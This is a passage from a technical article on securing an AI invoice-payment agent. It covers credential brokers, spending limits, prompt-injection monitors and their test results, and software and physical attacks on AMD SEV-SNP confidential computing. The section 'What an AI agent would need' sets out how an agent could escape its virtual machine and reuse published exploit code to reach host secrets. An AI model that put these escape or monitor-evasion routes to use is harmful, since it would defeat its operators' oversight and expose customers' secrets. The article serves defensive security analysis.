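Broad permissions are a larger problem, because a broker that adds a powerful token to every request lets the agent do everything the token permits, such as deleting data. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats by likelihood and impact, with a maximum score of 25, before and after adding their broker. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are their own judgements, but the reasoning behind them is sound.

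A request can also follow every rule about its destination and form while carrying data that the agent had no right to send. For example, if suppliers can read the reference line on their payments, a hidden instruction could make the agent write another supplier's bank details there. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) studies such requests. Its monitor checks where each value in a request came from, and it takes the permitted fields from the tool's registration instead of from the model. The invoice company could avoid the problem by having the broker write the reference line.

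The broker's information may be wrong. *Agenra* describes a compromised directory that supplies a false address, which the monitor then uses as its rules require. If the agent can edit the supplier list, or persuade a colleague's agent to edit it, the list offers no protection. Someone other than the agent must approve new suppliers and changes to account numbers.

A broker also concentrates secrets. In June 2024 Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for applications on its platform, and advised affected customers to replace them. A company that stores fifty tokens in one broker has fewer copies to protect, but an attacker who breaks into the broker may obtain all fifty.

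### The largest remaining loss

Suppose the company's broker pays only registered suppliers, up to €20,000 a day in total, and the provider accepts at most €5,000 per payment. As in the earlier example, an attacker steers the agent for six hours and has it request a payment every five minutes. Without the daily limit, those 72 payments could total €360,000.

A daily limit can be less strict than it sounds. If the count returns to zero at midnight, the attacker can spend €20,000 just before midnight and another €20,000 just after. A rolling limit, which covers any period of 24 hours, prevents this. For a limit of D euros and an intrusion of E hours, the most that can leave the company is as follows, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number:

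```
limit per calendar day:      D × (⌈E/24⌉ + 1)
limit in any 24 hours:       D × ⌈E/24⌉
```

| Rules in the broker | Most that can leave in six hours | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|
| None | €360,000 | Anyone with a bank account |
| Payee list | €360,000 | Registered suppliers |
| Payee list and €20,000 per calendar day | €40,000 | Registered suppliers |
| Payee list and €20,000 in any 24 hours | €20,000 | Registered suppliers |

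The payee list matters as much as the limit because it stops an outsider who steers the agent from paying himself. He can still make the company overpay its suppliers, but the company can ask honest ones to return the money. A dishonest supplier can still collect up to €20,000. If the broker also requires each payment to match an open, unpaid order, that supplier can collect no more than the value of his own open orders.

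The amount lost depends heavily on how soon the company notices. A patient attacker who stays within the rolling limit for 30 days can make €600,000 of false payments, more than the quick attacker could make with no limit. If the company compares payments with deliveries every week and stops the agent as soon as it finds a false payment, the maximum is €140,000. A lower limit also helps, but it delays real payments in busy weeks, and the attacker can use up the whole limit to make genuine suppliers wait.

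These figures are upper bounds only if the broker counts correctly. If two requests arrive together and the broker checks both before recording either, the total can exceed the limit. The broker should reserve the amount before sending the request, and count a payment as made if the provider's response is lost. The running total must also survive a restart. An attacker who can restore an older copy of the total can spend the same allowance again, so the broker needs a monotonic counter or a record on another machine.

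### Rules and intentions

Critics of this approach object that rules can't express what the user wants. The request "Pay supplier 208 €4,200" is the same whether the company intends the payment or the request results from a false invoice. Asking the agent to state its purpose doesn't help much because, as *AgentCap* (2026) points out, the model supplies that statement itself.

Formal work supports the objection. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) compares an agent that an attacker can influence with a reference agent that always follows its plan, and puts both under the same monitor. When a design is insecure under this analysis, the usual reason is that the monitor's rules permit an injected tool call that the reference agent could not have made, so the attacker doesn't have to bypass the monitor.

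Several systems make the rules more precise by tracking where values come from. *AgentCap* rejects a protected value, such as an account number, if it appears only in untrusted text, but accepts it if it also appears in the user's task. CaMeL, which *ConfGuard* (2026) summarises, derives the plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted, then tracks each value as it runs the plan. It completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test, so this protection can make an agent somewhat less useful. *ConfGuard* itself, a monitor for agents that maintain machinery, checks whether a value is physically plausible for the machine. The invoice company could similarly hold back an invoice that is ten times a supplier's usual amount.

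A monitor can also withdraw tools once the agent has read something untrusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) includes this option in its formal model. After the agent opens an invoice, for example, the monitor could stop it from writing free-form emails but would still have to let it make payments, because its job is to read invoices and then pay them.

These rules don't reveal whether a well-made invoice is fraudulent. One reply is that they don't have to, as long as they keep the damage small. I find this convincing for payments, which a broker can count and a company can sometimes recover, but much less so for confidential information. A token is only a few dozen characters long, so one permitted message can be enough to leak it, and a daily limit on messages can't undo the leak. It is better to keep such secrets out of the agent's reach.

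### When the monitor needs trusted hardware

On the company's own server, an ordinary operating system can keep the agent away from the broker if the two run under different user accounts. This protects the broker from a hidden instruction or a malicious tool that has only the agent's rights. Jin, Guo and Cheung assume the attacker has no administrator rights, since an administrator could read the broker's memory or replace its program. If the agent maintains the server, the company can move the broker to another machine where the agent has no account.

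Trusted hardware becomes useful when the company doesn't trust whoever controls the broker's machine, such as a cloud operator. For this case, Jin, Guo and Cheung propose putting the broker's keys and policy checks in a TEE. Attestation could then show the company that the approved broker had started, much as Proof-of-Guardrail does for a guardrail.

### Omega

Omega, the system by Bodea and colleagues, puts the monitor and the agents in one confidential virtual machine on AMD SEV-SNP, with the language model on a confidential NVIDIA H100 GPU. A small security program runs at the highest privilege level, the software that enforces the policy runs at the next, and the agents and the model run below that. The threat model includes a cloud operator who controls the hypervisor, the network and the storage, but excludes physical attacks, side channels (leaks through effects such as timing) and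 denial of service.

An Omega policy can restrict which services an agent contacts, which functions it calls, what values it passes and how often it calls them. In Omega's notation, a rule for the invoice agent might look like this, where "le" means "less than or equal to":

```
pay :- endpointIs("payment-provider") ∧ functionIs("transfer")
       ∧ isInList(argVal("supplier"), approved_suppliers)
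       ∧ le(argVal("amount"), 5000)
       ∧ le(numCalls("transfer"), 4)
```

This allows four transfers of up to €5,000 each. The language's published functions count calls but don't add up amounts over time, so a rolling limit in euros would require extending the language.

Bodea and colleagues tested the policies with simulated tools and the model GPT OSS 120B. They used 20 user requests for each of five kinds of attack, placed a malicious instruction in the model's context and repeated the test ten times.

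| Attack | Success without policy | Success with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sending private data out | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeating a permitted action | 90% | 0% |
| Opening forbidden files | 100% | 0% |
| Using privileged tools | 99.5% | 0% |
| Changing the user's task | 100% | 0% if the user refuses |

The researchers wrote both the attacks and the rules against them, so the zeros show that the monitor enforced its rules but are little evidence of how it would handle attacks that a policy's author had not foreseen. In the last row, a user asks the agent to transfer $125, and the hidden instruction tells it to add $1,000. No fixed rule in the test could determine which amount the user intended, so Omega asked the user.

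The agent also did less useful work under attack. GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call in 99% of cases without an attack, 71.2% under attack, and 81% under attack with the policy active. Blocking a bad call sometimes helped the model return to its task, because it received an error message and tried again. Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for the model's answer.

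The policy software produced all of these security results. It would have blocked the same calls on an ordinary server, and the prototype didn't use the hardware's privilege levels. The hardware protects against other attackers. Encrypted memory and attestation should stop a cloud operator from reading the agents' data or switching off the policy unnoticed. The privilege levels are meant to protect the monitor from an agent that takes over the operating system around it.

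Putting many agents in one virtual machine also saves startup time and memory. An agent started about 181 times faster than a separate confidential virtual machine, and a group of agents needed roughly a tenth of the memory that separate machines would. But each turn of the agent's loop took 36% longer on average than in ordinary containers, partly because the GPU ran in confidential mode.

### AgenTEE

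*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent's program, the language model and each outside application in separate realms on a phone or similar device. Realms are the protected virtual machines of Arm CCA. They exchange messages through CAEC, which lets them share confidential memory.

AgenTEE assumes that the companies behind the agent, the model and the applications trust neither one another nor the device's ordinary software. They all trust Arm's hardware and its supervising firmware, which has about 27,000 lines of code, compared with about 300,000 in the hypervisor they no longer have to trust. The design does not cover physical attacks or side channels, and it assumes that users trust their own devices to pass on their requests.

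Arm CCA hardware was not yet on sale when the paper appeared in April 2026, so the researchers used a prototype on a small development board. They compared three ways of separating the agent from the model. With Llama 3.2 1B, a chatbot took 277.8 seconds to answer when the agent and model ran as ordinary processes, 284.9 seconds in ordinary virtual machines and 289.6 seconds in realms. Across all the tests, realms increased the total time for an answer by at most 5.14% compared with ordinary processes, and the model's part of that time by at most 6.57%. The answers took minutes because the board is slow and the model had no GPU, so the percentages are more informative than the times, though the percentages may also differ on commercial hardware.

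If a payment provider offered its application in a realm, the payment token could stay there, and an agent in another realm couldn't read it even with the help of a compromised operating system. But Abdollahi and colleagues describe no policy on tool calls, so the payment application would have to check the payee and the daily limit itself. Otherwise it would pay the false invoice when the agent asked. The hardware is needed only if the device's operating system, or someone who controls it, can't be trusted. If they can be, ordinary process isolation can keep the agent from the token.

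### AttestMCP

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes AttestMCP as an extension of the Model Context Protocol that relies on ordinary certificates and message authentication codes. The name AttestMCP suggests trusted hardware, and Forough and colleagues classify it as "TEE-backed", but the original paper doesn't support this.

The AttestMCP extension addresses three weaknesses in the protocol. A tool server can claim any capability without proof. It can also send the agent's model a prompt labelled as if the user had written it, and none of the three applications the researchers examined showed users the difference. Text from one server can also cause the agent to take actions on another. AttestMCP requires a signed certificate that lists what each server may do, authenticates every message, labels prompts that come from servers, and asks the user before data passes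 between servers.

Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios with three models from 2024. Attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time when the tools were connected directly, 52.8% through the ordinary protocol and 12.4% with the AttestMCP extension, which added 8.3 milliseconds to a typical first message. Most of the remaining successful attacks used malicious text in documents that an authorised server had retrieved, which a certificate doesn't prevent.

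The researchers also measured what it costs to restrict the flow of data between servers:

| Data flow between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Only with the user's permission | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| None | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP asks for the user's permission by default, but the paper reports the same 8.7% success rate for attacks between servers as it does with no data flow at all. The overall rate of 12.4% may therefore reflect a setting stricter than the default, in which agents complete far fewer tasks.

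These results did not rely on hardware protection, and the scheme doesn't need it to defend against a malicious tool server on another machine. Someone who controls the host could still read the authentication keys from memory and forge messages. A TEE could protect those keys, but it wouldn't make an authorised server's documents any safer.

### What a person's approval adds

A person can know facts that aren't in any rule, such as whether the goods on an invoice arrived. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes explicit user consent before an action as one of the protocol's main security principles. Kenney and colleagues recommend requiring approval for money transfers, deletions, publication, permission changes and bulk exports.

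The agent must not write the approval message, because it could describe a different payment from the one it requested. The broker should compose the message from the request it is about to send, show it on a device the agent doesn't control, and send exactly that request once the person agrees. The Bybit signers lacked this protection when they relied on a website that attackers had altered.

Ganesan proposes two forms of approval. A person signs a mandate in advance stating what the agent may do in routine work, and approves each sensitive action individually, on another device if necessary. The system's records link each action to the credential used and the person who authorised it.

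People approve carelessly when they have to approve too often. Maloyan and Namiot warn that their results assume users who read every prompt, and Omega's result of zero for changed tasks depends on the same assumption. To ask for approval less often, the invoice company should have the broker limit the total it pays without approval rather than the size of each payment, because an attacker can split a large payment into smaller ones. If that total is €5,000 in any 24 hours, an attacker who steers the agent for six hours can cause at most €5,000 of false payments before he also has to deceive an employee. The overall limit of €20,000 still applies if he succeeds.

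## Software attacks by a hostile host

If the invoice company runs its broker in a confidential virtual machine, an attacker with a host administrator's access has to break the TEE to reach the payment token or change the payment limits. The attacker could be a dishonest cloud employee, an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, or an agent that maintains the cloud company's servers.

Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least eight software attacks that a hostile host could use against AMD's SEV-SNP without anyone opening the server. Several let the host read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory, which SEV-SNP is designed to prevent. These are laboratory demonstrations, but they show limits to how far a customer can rely on that protection.

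### Misrouted writes at start-up

AMD builds its server processors from several small chips and joins them with an interconnect called Infinity Fabric. One part of it, the Data Fabric, routes each memory request by its address. Some addresses lead to main memory and others to devices such as network cards, which the processor reads and writes as if they were memory. The correct routes depend on the motherboard and the installed devices, so software has to set them each time the server starts.

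On an ordinary server, the owner trusts the firmware and the hypervisor to set these rules correctly. SEV-SNP treats both as hostile, but *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* points out that both can still change how the interconnect behaves. In a normal start, the work goes as follows:

1. AMD's security processor sets the rules for main memory and starts one of the main cores.
2. That core runs the motherboard's firmware, known as the UEFI or BIOS, which sets the rules for devices.
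3. The firmware asks the security processor to lock the rules.
4. The hypervisor asks the security processor to switch on SEV-SNP. The security processor then writes the first entries of the table of page owners into main memory.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) reports two faults in this arrangement. The security processor never checked that the firmware had requested the lock, so malicious firmware could leave the device rules open to change. Also, when a main-memory rule and a device rule covered the same address, the Data Fabric followed the main-memory rule for requests from the main cores but the device rule for requests from the security processor.

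A hostile host can therefore add a device rule that covers the table of page owners. The security processor's writes then go to a device address instead of the table, but start-up finishes without an error. The hypervisor can then change the table's entries. The researchers couldn't tell whether the odd routing was a hardware bug or a deliberate choice by AMD.

### From a broken table to the agent's memory

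Even with control of the table, the hypervisor can't obtain the key that encrypts the invoice agent's memory, so Schlüter and colleagues made the security processor decrypt the memory.

SEV-SNP has a debug mode that lets the hypervisor use the security processor to decrypt a guest's memory. A single bit determines whether this mode is available for a guest. The security processor keeps that bit in a page of encrypted data about the guest, and only the table of page owners stops the hypervisor from overwriting the page. The data has no authentication tag like the one AES-GCM produces, so the security processor can't detect a change.

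The attacker can't choose what altered ciphertext will decrypt to, but he needs only one bit to come out right. Changing a 16-byte block makes the whole block decrypt to bits that look random, so each attempt succeeds with probability ½. The expected number of attempts is:

```
1 × 1/2  +  2 × 1/4  +  3 × 1/8  +  …  =  2
```

In 1,006 trials, the researchers needed 1.97 attempts on average, and the attack took 1.59 milliseconds. The guest can't detect the failed attempts.

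The invoice company's key service checks that debug mode is off before it releases the payment token. This check doesn't help here, because the attacker turns debug mode on afterwards. The attestation report was accurate when the security processor signed it.

The attacker can also get the token by using the guest's measurement, which is stored in the same page of data. He starts an unmodified copy of the company's image and saves its encrypted measurement. He then starts a virtual machine running his own program and overwrites that machine's measurement with the saved one. The security processor signs a report that the approved program is running, and the key service sends the token to the attacker's program. This attack worked every time. It and the copying of Bob's medical record were both possible because nothing ties a ciphertext to the record it belongs to.

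### Mior and related attacks

*Mior* (2026), by an ETH Zurich team that includes some of the Fabricked researchers, became public in November. Like Fabricked, it misroutes the security processor's traffic at start-up, but it sends both writes and reads to a device that the attacker controls. The team used a graphics card's memory, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The researchers believe that the security processor reads its values back to check them. The card returned the right values, so the check passed while part of the real table, including the entry that protects the table itself, stayed empty.

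Mior has the same consequences as Fabricked. In all 1,000 attempts, the team turned on debug mode in a guest that had it disabled and could then read and write the guest's memory. They also made a malicious virtual machine's attestation report describe a harmless image. Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding switched on, an option that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory. According to the team, Mior is a separate flaw that the fix for Fabricked doesn't address.

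Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware, as well as a suitable device in the server. Servers that run language models usually have such a device already, because they contain graphics cards.

Three more attacks target the same security processor or its table:

- *RMPocalypse* (2025) corrupts the table at start-up and affects all three processor generations that support SEV-SNP, which AMD calls Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5.
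- Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, trick the security processor into writing values that the attacker has chosen. They call this a confused deputy attack, because the hypervisor borrows the security processor's permissions.
- Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *Staleus*, exploit the processor's caches, small fast memories that may hold newer data than main memory. A hypervisor can change a setting so that the security processor ignores the caches. It then reads old data, and a cached value can later overwrite what it has written.

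Staleus needs only hypervisor privileges, so an attacker who can't install his own firmware could still use it to reach the same debug mode and gain the same access to memory.

The overview argues that Infinity Fabric has too many interdependent settings to test exhaustively or verify formally. It comes from people with an interest in drawing attention to their own subject, but later attacks support its argument. The overview listed two attacks, Fabricked and BreakFAST, and two more, Staleus and Mior, have since followed.

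### StackWarp and a single faulty signature

*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes the guest's programs malfunction without changing the table of page owners. A running program keeps local values and return addresses in an area of memory called the stack. A register called the stack pointer holds the current position in the stack. Programs move this pointer constantly, so AMD's processors contain a circuit called the stack engine that speeds up the moves.

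An undocumented control bit turns the stack engine on and off. With simultaneous multithreading (SMT), one physical core runs two threads at once, and both share this bit. A hypervisor running on one thread can flip the bit while the guest runs on the other, which shifts the guest's stack pointer by an amount the attacker controls. The guest's program then reads the wrong value from its stack or returns to the wrong place in its code.

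The researchers found the bit by systematically searching the processor's control registers. They used it to bypass a password check for remote logins, gain administrator rights, and run their own code in the guest's kernel. An attacker who runs code in the kernel can read the invoice agent's token like any other data in the virtual machine.

The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that, in another test, researchers used a single faulty signature to recover a 2,048-bit private key for RSA, a widely used signature method. A shortcut in how programs compute these signatures makes this possible. An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes p and q, and anyone who finds one of the primes can compute the private key. To save time, a program computes the signature once modulo p and once modulo q, then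 combines the two results.

Suppose the shifted stack spoils only the half for q. Let m be the number that the program signs, e the public exponent and s′ the faulty signature:

```
s′^e  =  m   modulo p
s′^e  ≠  m   modulo q
gcd(s′^e − m, N)  =  p
```

The difference s′^e − m is divisible by p but not by q, so its greatest common divisor with N is p. With p = 5, q = 11, N = 55, e = 3 and m = 7, the correct signature is 28, because 28³ leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 55. If the second half of the calculation goes wrong, the program might output 18. Dividing 18³ by 55 leaves a remainder of 2, which differs from 7 by 5, and the greatest common divisor of 5 and 55 is 5, which is p. A computer can find the greatest common divisor almost as easily for real keys.

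The invoice company would be exposed if it kept an RSA payment key in the virtual machine's memory and signed there. If the host disturbed the signing, the payment provider would reject the faulty signature, but the host could use it to recover the key. The signing program can guard against this by checking each signature before sending it, although the host might disturb that check too. Keeping the key in a separate TPM or HSM would avoid this attack, because the signing would happen outside the guest's processor core.

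### Skyfall and data left in the cache

With Skyfall, the host reads data that the processor should have cleared. A processor keeps recently used data in its first-level cache, which can store each piece of data in one of several places, called ways. To save time, AMD's processors predict the way from a short hash of the address. Two addresses can have the same hash, so the prediction may lead to someone else's data. The processor then compares the full addresses and discards the result if they don't match, but it may briefly use the wrong data first. Differences in timing can reveal that data. AMD disclosed a group of such flaws, the Transient Scheduler Attacks, in July 2025.

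*SKYFALL*, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, shows that AMD's countermeasures had gaps. The processor also computes these hashes for physical addresses, so an attacker can choose one of their own addresses whose hash matches that of protected data. The attack also requires the protected data to be in the cache. The researchers arranged this by making a virtual machine fail to start, which left part of its saved state in the cache without the usual clean-up.

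The Hacker News reports that the team recovered a guest's saved register values and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, the researchers changed the test machine's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could instead use SEV-Step, a tool that lets a hypervisor run a guest one instruction at a time, until the key appears in the registers. If that works in practice, the host can decrypt the agent's whole disk, since it already stores the ciphertext.

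Similar leaks have affected Intel. In 2018, an attack called Foreshadow read the contents of SGX enclaves from the first-level cache.

### The root seed of EPYC Milan

Fabricked and Mior forge the contents of a report, but AMD's security processor still has to sign it. Shen and Qin's attack on EPYC Milan extracts the secret from which a chip derives its attestation keys, so the processor no longer has to sign the forged report.

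AMD designed these keys to limit the damage from a flaw in old firmware. Each firmware version has a number from 0 to 255, and the chip computes a seed for each version by hashing repeatedly:

```
seed(255)    =  starting value
seed(v − 1)  =  H(seed(v))
```

Suppose AMD releases version 29 to fix a flaw. An attacker who has extracted the seed for version 28 can compute the seeds for earlier versions, but would have to reverse the hash function to get the seed for version 29. A verifier that accepts only version 29 or later is therefore safe from this attacker. Someone with the starting value, however, can hash it 226 times to get the seed for version 29, and can compute the seed for any version that AMD releases later in the same way. AMD repeats this chain for each layer of firmware, and the root seed is the starting value of the first chain.

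Shen and Qin tested an EPYC 7413. Their attack requires writing older firmware to the motherboard's flash chip, for example through the small computer that administrators use to manage a server remotely. They first exploited a flaw that AMD had mentioned in a 2021 bulletin without technical details. They reported this first part to AMD in January 2026 and the seed extraction in April. The embargo on the first part ended on 12 May.

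Firmware updates can't repair a chip whose root seed an attacker already has, because they change only how many times the chip hashes the seed. One chip's seed is enough to deceive a key service that accepts any genuine AMD processor. The attacker could sign a false report on a laptop, without a TEE. Shen and Qin claim the result only for Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The invoice company could protect itself by refusing reports from Milan processors, or by accepting only particular chips it has reason to trust.

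### Leaks that need no break

A host can learn secrets even if every check in the TEE works. The hypervisor can still track which memory pages a guest uses, and if a program uses different pages for different secrets, the order of page accesses reveals something about the secrets.

Suppose the invoice agent's software looks up each word of an email in a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, and each entry takes 32 bytes. A page of 4,096 bytes contains 128 entries, so the whole vocabulary occupies 1,000 pages. A host that sees which page the program reads can narrow the word down from 128,000 possibilities to 128, and can narrow it further by considering which words are likely to follow each other. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the host doesn't need to read the page's contents.

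Repeated ciphertext can also reveal secrets. On SEV-SNP, writing the same data twice to the same address produces the same ciphertext. If a program stores a 0 or a 1 there for each bit of a key, a host that can read the ciphertext sees one of two values each time and can reconstruct the key. Schlüter and colleagues mention two attacks, Hypertheft and Ciphersteal, that used ciphertext to extract neural networks' weights and users' inputs. Ciphertext hiding blocks this leak but doesn't conceal which pages a guest uses.

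Power consumption can also leak a guest's secrets. PowerHooK, an attack on SEV-ES (an older version of AMD's technology) and SEV-SNP, makes the processor repeat parts of the guest's program speculatively, running them in advance and then discarding the results. The repetition makes small differences in power use easier to measure, and the researchers recovered bytes of an AES key. AMD replied that the researchers had found another way to exploit known vulnerabilities. It said that a fully malicious hypervisor is outside the threat model of SEV-ES, and that on SEV-SNP the attack depends on access to the processor's power-measurement interface. AMD points to a supported configuration for that interface.

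AMD's reply is reasonable on the question of responsibility, because a chip maker can't prevent every program from revealing its secrets through its behaviour. But documenting the leak doesn't help a customer whose AES key leaks. The reply also leaves the invoice company to learn that the power setting exists, get its cloud provider to use it, and find out whether the attestation report shows it.

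The company also has to choose software whose memory use and timing don't depend on secrets. Good cryptographic libraries already meet this requirement, so the payment key may be fairly safe. An agent's other software usually doesn't meet it, because the steps taken by a program such as a document reader or language runtime depend on the text it processes. Rewriting such a program to hide this would make it much slower. Emails and invoices are therefore harder than keys to protect from a patient host.

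### Which servers have the fixes

The table shows what each attack requires and how far AMD's fixes had progressed by mid-November 2026.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Processors | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | Firmware from November and December 2025 |
| StackWarp | Hypervisor, with SMT switched on | EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | Microcode from July and October 2025 |
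| Milan seed extraction | All host software, including the flash chip | EPYC 7003 (Milan) | None can restore the secrecy of an extracted seed |
| Mior | Hypervisor, motherboard firmware and a device such as a graphics card | Tested on an EPYC 9135 (Zen 5); Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | Security-processor firmware dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | EPYC server processors | Microcode dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

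Embedded versions of these chips, which go into equipment such as network appliances, often get fixes later. AMD's StackWarp bulletin, *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, lists two options for the embedded 8004 series, microcode from October 2025 and platform firmware from February 2026. Microcode is the built-in code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. Until a server has the StackWarp fix, its operator can switch off SMT, though this slows the server somewhat.

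The customer can't install any of these updates and must rely on the cloud company, which SEV-SNP treats as a possible attacker. The customer can, however, have its key service reject old versions. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the bulletin on Fabricked, gives the lowest acceptable firmware value for each series: 29 for the EPYC 7003, 28 for the 8004 and 9004, and 5 for the 9005.

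This check remains useful even though Fabricked can forge a report. The attacker changes only the measurement, and the genuine security processor still signs with the key for its real firmware version, so the key service can recognise an unpatched server. The Milan extraction defeats the check because the attacker can sign for any version.

Strict version checks can also interrupt the invoice company's work. A key service that required the Mior fix in November 2026 might have rejected many servers whose manufacturers were still waiting for AMD's platform firmware. The company would then have had to stop its payments or accept a known flaw for a few more weeks.

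Severity scores are a poor guide to which patches to install first. AMD gave Fabricked 5.9 out of 10 and StackWarp 4.6, partly because an attacker needs administrator rights on the host. Those rights are hard to get for attacks on most software, but a TEE is meant to withstand an attacker who already has them. AMD also scored Fabricked as causing no loss of confidentiality, although Schlüter and colleagues could read any part of the guest's memory. A company that installs patches in order of score would probably leave these two until late.

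Customers also learn about flaws after their cloud providers do. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD on 3 August 2025, AMD released the main fixes between 26 November and 15 December, and the public bulletin followed on 14 April 2026. The researchers acknowledge that cloud providers must hear of a flaw early to install the fix, even though a provider may be the attacker.

Moving to Intel doesn't remove the problem. Schlüter and colleagues couldn't examine whether Intel TDX has a flaw like Fabricked because Intel doesn't document the relevant checks. The lack of a published attack is therefore weak evidence of safety. They note that Google's security researchers found no weakness of this kind in an earlier review of TDX, but also complained about missing source code. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities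 in November, including critical flaws in Intel's TDX software. Some fixes from that round were still pending or unavailable.

A customer with a vulnerable TEE is mostly in the same position as one with an ordinary virtual machine, where the host can already read everything. The Mior team notes that the attack therefore gives the host nothing new against ordinary machines. The greater danger is that the customer has relied on attestation and released secrets that it would never have put on an ordinary rented server.

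### What an AI agent would need

The invoice agent can't carry out these attacks from inside its virtual machine, because they all require control of the host. It would first have to escape through a flaw in the hypervisor. KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* (2026) describes a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, that might allow this. On AMD servers that let a virtual machine run its own virtual machines, the flaw lets one of the inner machines reach the host's memory. An agent that wants only the company's payment token has little reason to escape, since it can already use the token or ask the broker to. Escaping would be more useful if the agent, or someone steering it, wanted other customers' secrets.

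A maintenance agent with full administrator rights on the host is much closer to being able to carry out these attacks. On a vulnerable server, StackWarp, Skyfall and Staleus need only the hypervisor privileges the agent already has. Fabricked and Mior also require modified firmware and a restart, which would interrupt every virtual machine on the server and might attract attention. Many motherboards accept only firmware signed by their maker. A cloud company that designs its own boards can get around this restriction, but an agent with rights on a single server probably can't.

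AI agents can gain high privileges. In July 2026, the agents in OpenAI's tests obtained administrator rights on Hugging Face's clusters, though a cluster administrator doesn't necessarily control the underlying hypervisor or firmware.

An agent wouldn't need to rediscover the known flaws. Schlüter and colleagues have published their code, as have Shen and Qin, and the code for Mior and Skyfall is also public. The two main software parts of Fabricked total about 450 lines. Published code helps defenders test their servers, but it also reduces the work for an agent that can already write and run programs in the host's kernel. However, the published firmware for Fabricked fits one particular motherboard, and an agent would have to adapt it to another without leaving the server unable to start.

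A maintenance agent that can also edit the key service's policy doesn't need a hardware flaw to get the keys. Companies should therefore not let the same person or agent administer both the host and the key service. This separation costs little and also helps against human attackers.

Finding a new flaw is a different task from using a known one, but parts of it would also suit an AI system. The StackWarp team flipped bits in control registers and watched for effects on a guest, a repetitive search that a program can run unattended. For Fabricked, the researchers read AMD's published source code, compared it with the firmware on their own server and worked out which commands the security processor accepted. AI agents can do such work, and AMD's openness gives them material to read. Schlüter and colleagues want that openness to continue.

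Other parts of the work depended on equipment. Schlüter and colleagues confirmed that the processor was running their modified firmware by having it show a sequence of codes on a small display on the motherboard. One early change left the server unable to start, and they write that debugging such errors without special hardware is extremely time-consuming. An AI system looking for similar flaws would need a server of the right type whose firmware it could replace, and a way to recover the machine after each failed attempt.

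## Physical attacks on encrypted memory

AMD could fix Fabricked with new firmware because the mistake was in how the processor checked its own settings. An attacker who can open the server doesn't need such a mistake. Memory modules are separate parts that plug into the motherboard, so everything the invoice agent's confidential virtual machine stores in memory travels over exposed wires. The processor encrypts this data before it leaves the chip, but Intel and AMD made two design choices that let them encrypt large memories with little overhead, and an attacker with access to those wires can exploit both.

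### The same value gives the same ciphertext

Server processors encrypt memory with methods such as AES-XTS, which combine the value with a key and the address where it belongs:

```
ciphertext = E(key, address, value)
```

*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that this is why identical data at the same address gives identical ciphertext until the key changes. AES-GCM avoids this repetition by using a new nonce for each encryption, but to use it, the processor would have to store a nonce for every memory block and change it at every write.

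Suppose a program copies one of four numbers into a memory cell, and two bits of a secret decide which one. An attacker has already watched this cell while it held numbers he knew, so he has a small dictionary:

| Secret bits | Number in the cell | Ciphertext on the wires |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 3 | 9a |
| 01 | 9 | 41 |
| 10 | 27 | c7 |
| 11 | 81 | 0e |

If the attacker now sees c7, 0e and 41 pass by, he knows that the secret bits are 10, 11 and 01 without needing the encryption key.

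The dictionary works only for data with few possible values. A payment token is a long random string, so an attacker can learn from its ciphertext only whether the token has changed. A calculation that uses a private key a few bits at a time is a much better target.

### Old data passes for new

The processor also doesn't check that the data it reads back is the data it last wrote. That guarantee is freshness, which the invoice agent's saved notes needed a monotonic counter to obtain. Suppose the company's broker runs in a confidential virtual machine and keeps its running total of payments in one memory cell. An attacker can change the contents of the memory module:

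| Step | Total the broker last wrote | Ciphertext in memory | Total the broker reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day begins | €0 | b4 | €0 |
| The broker pays €20,000 | €20,000 | 5d | €20,000 |
| The attacker puts b4 back | €20,000 | b4 | €0 |

The old ciphertext decrypts correctly because the key and the address haven't changed, and the broker allows another €20,000. SEV-SNP's table of page owners stops a hypervisor from writing old ciphertext back. But the processor checks the table before a write leaves the chip, so the table can't stop someone who alters the memory from outside the chip.

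### The integrity tree in early SGX

Intel's first SGX processors protected against both problems. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes the method, which gives each block of data a counter that goes up at every write. The counter is an input to the encryption, so the same value encrypts differently each time. It is also an input to an authentication tag, which the processor checks when it reads the block.

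An attacker could still restore an old block together with its old counter and tag. The processor therefore protects the counters with another tag, which depends on a counter inside the chip. With four data blocks D, their counters c and a root counter, a small version looks like this:

```
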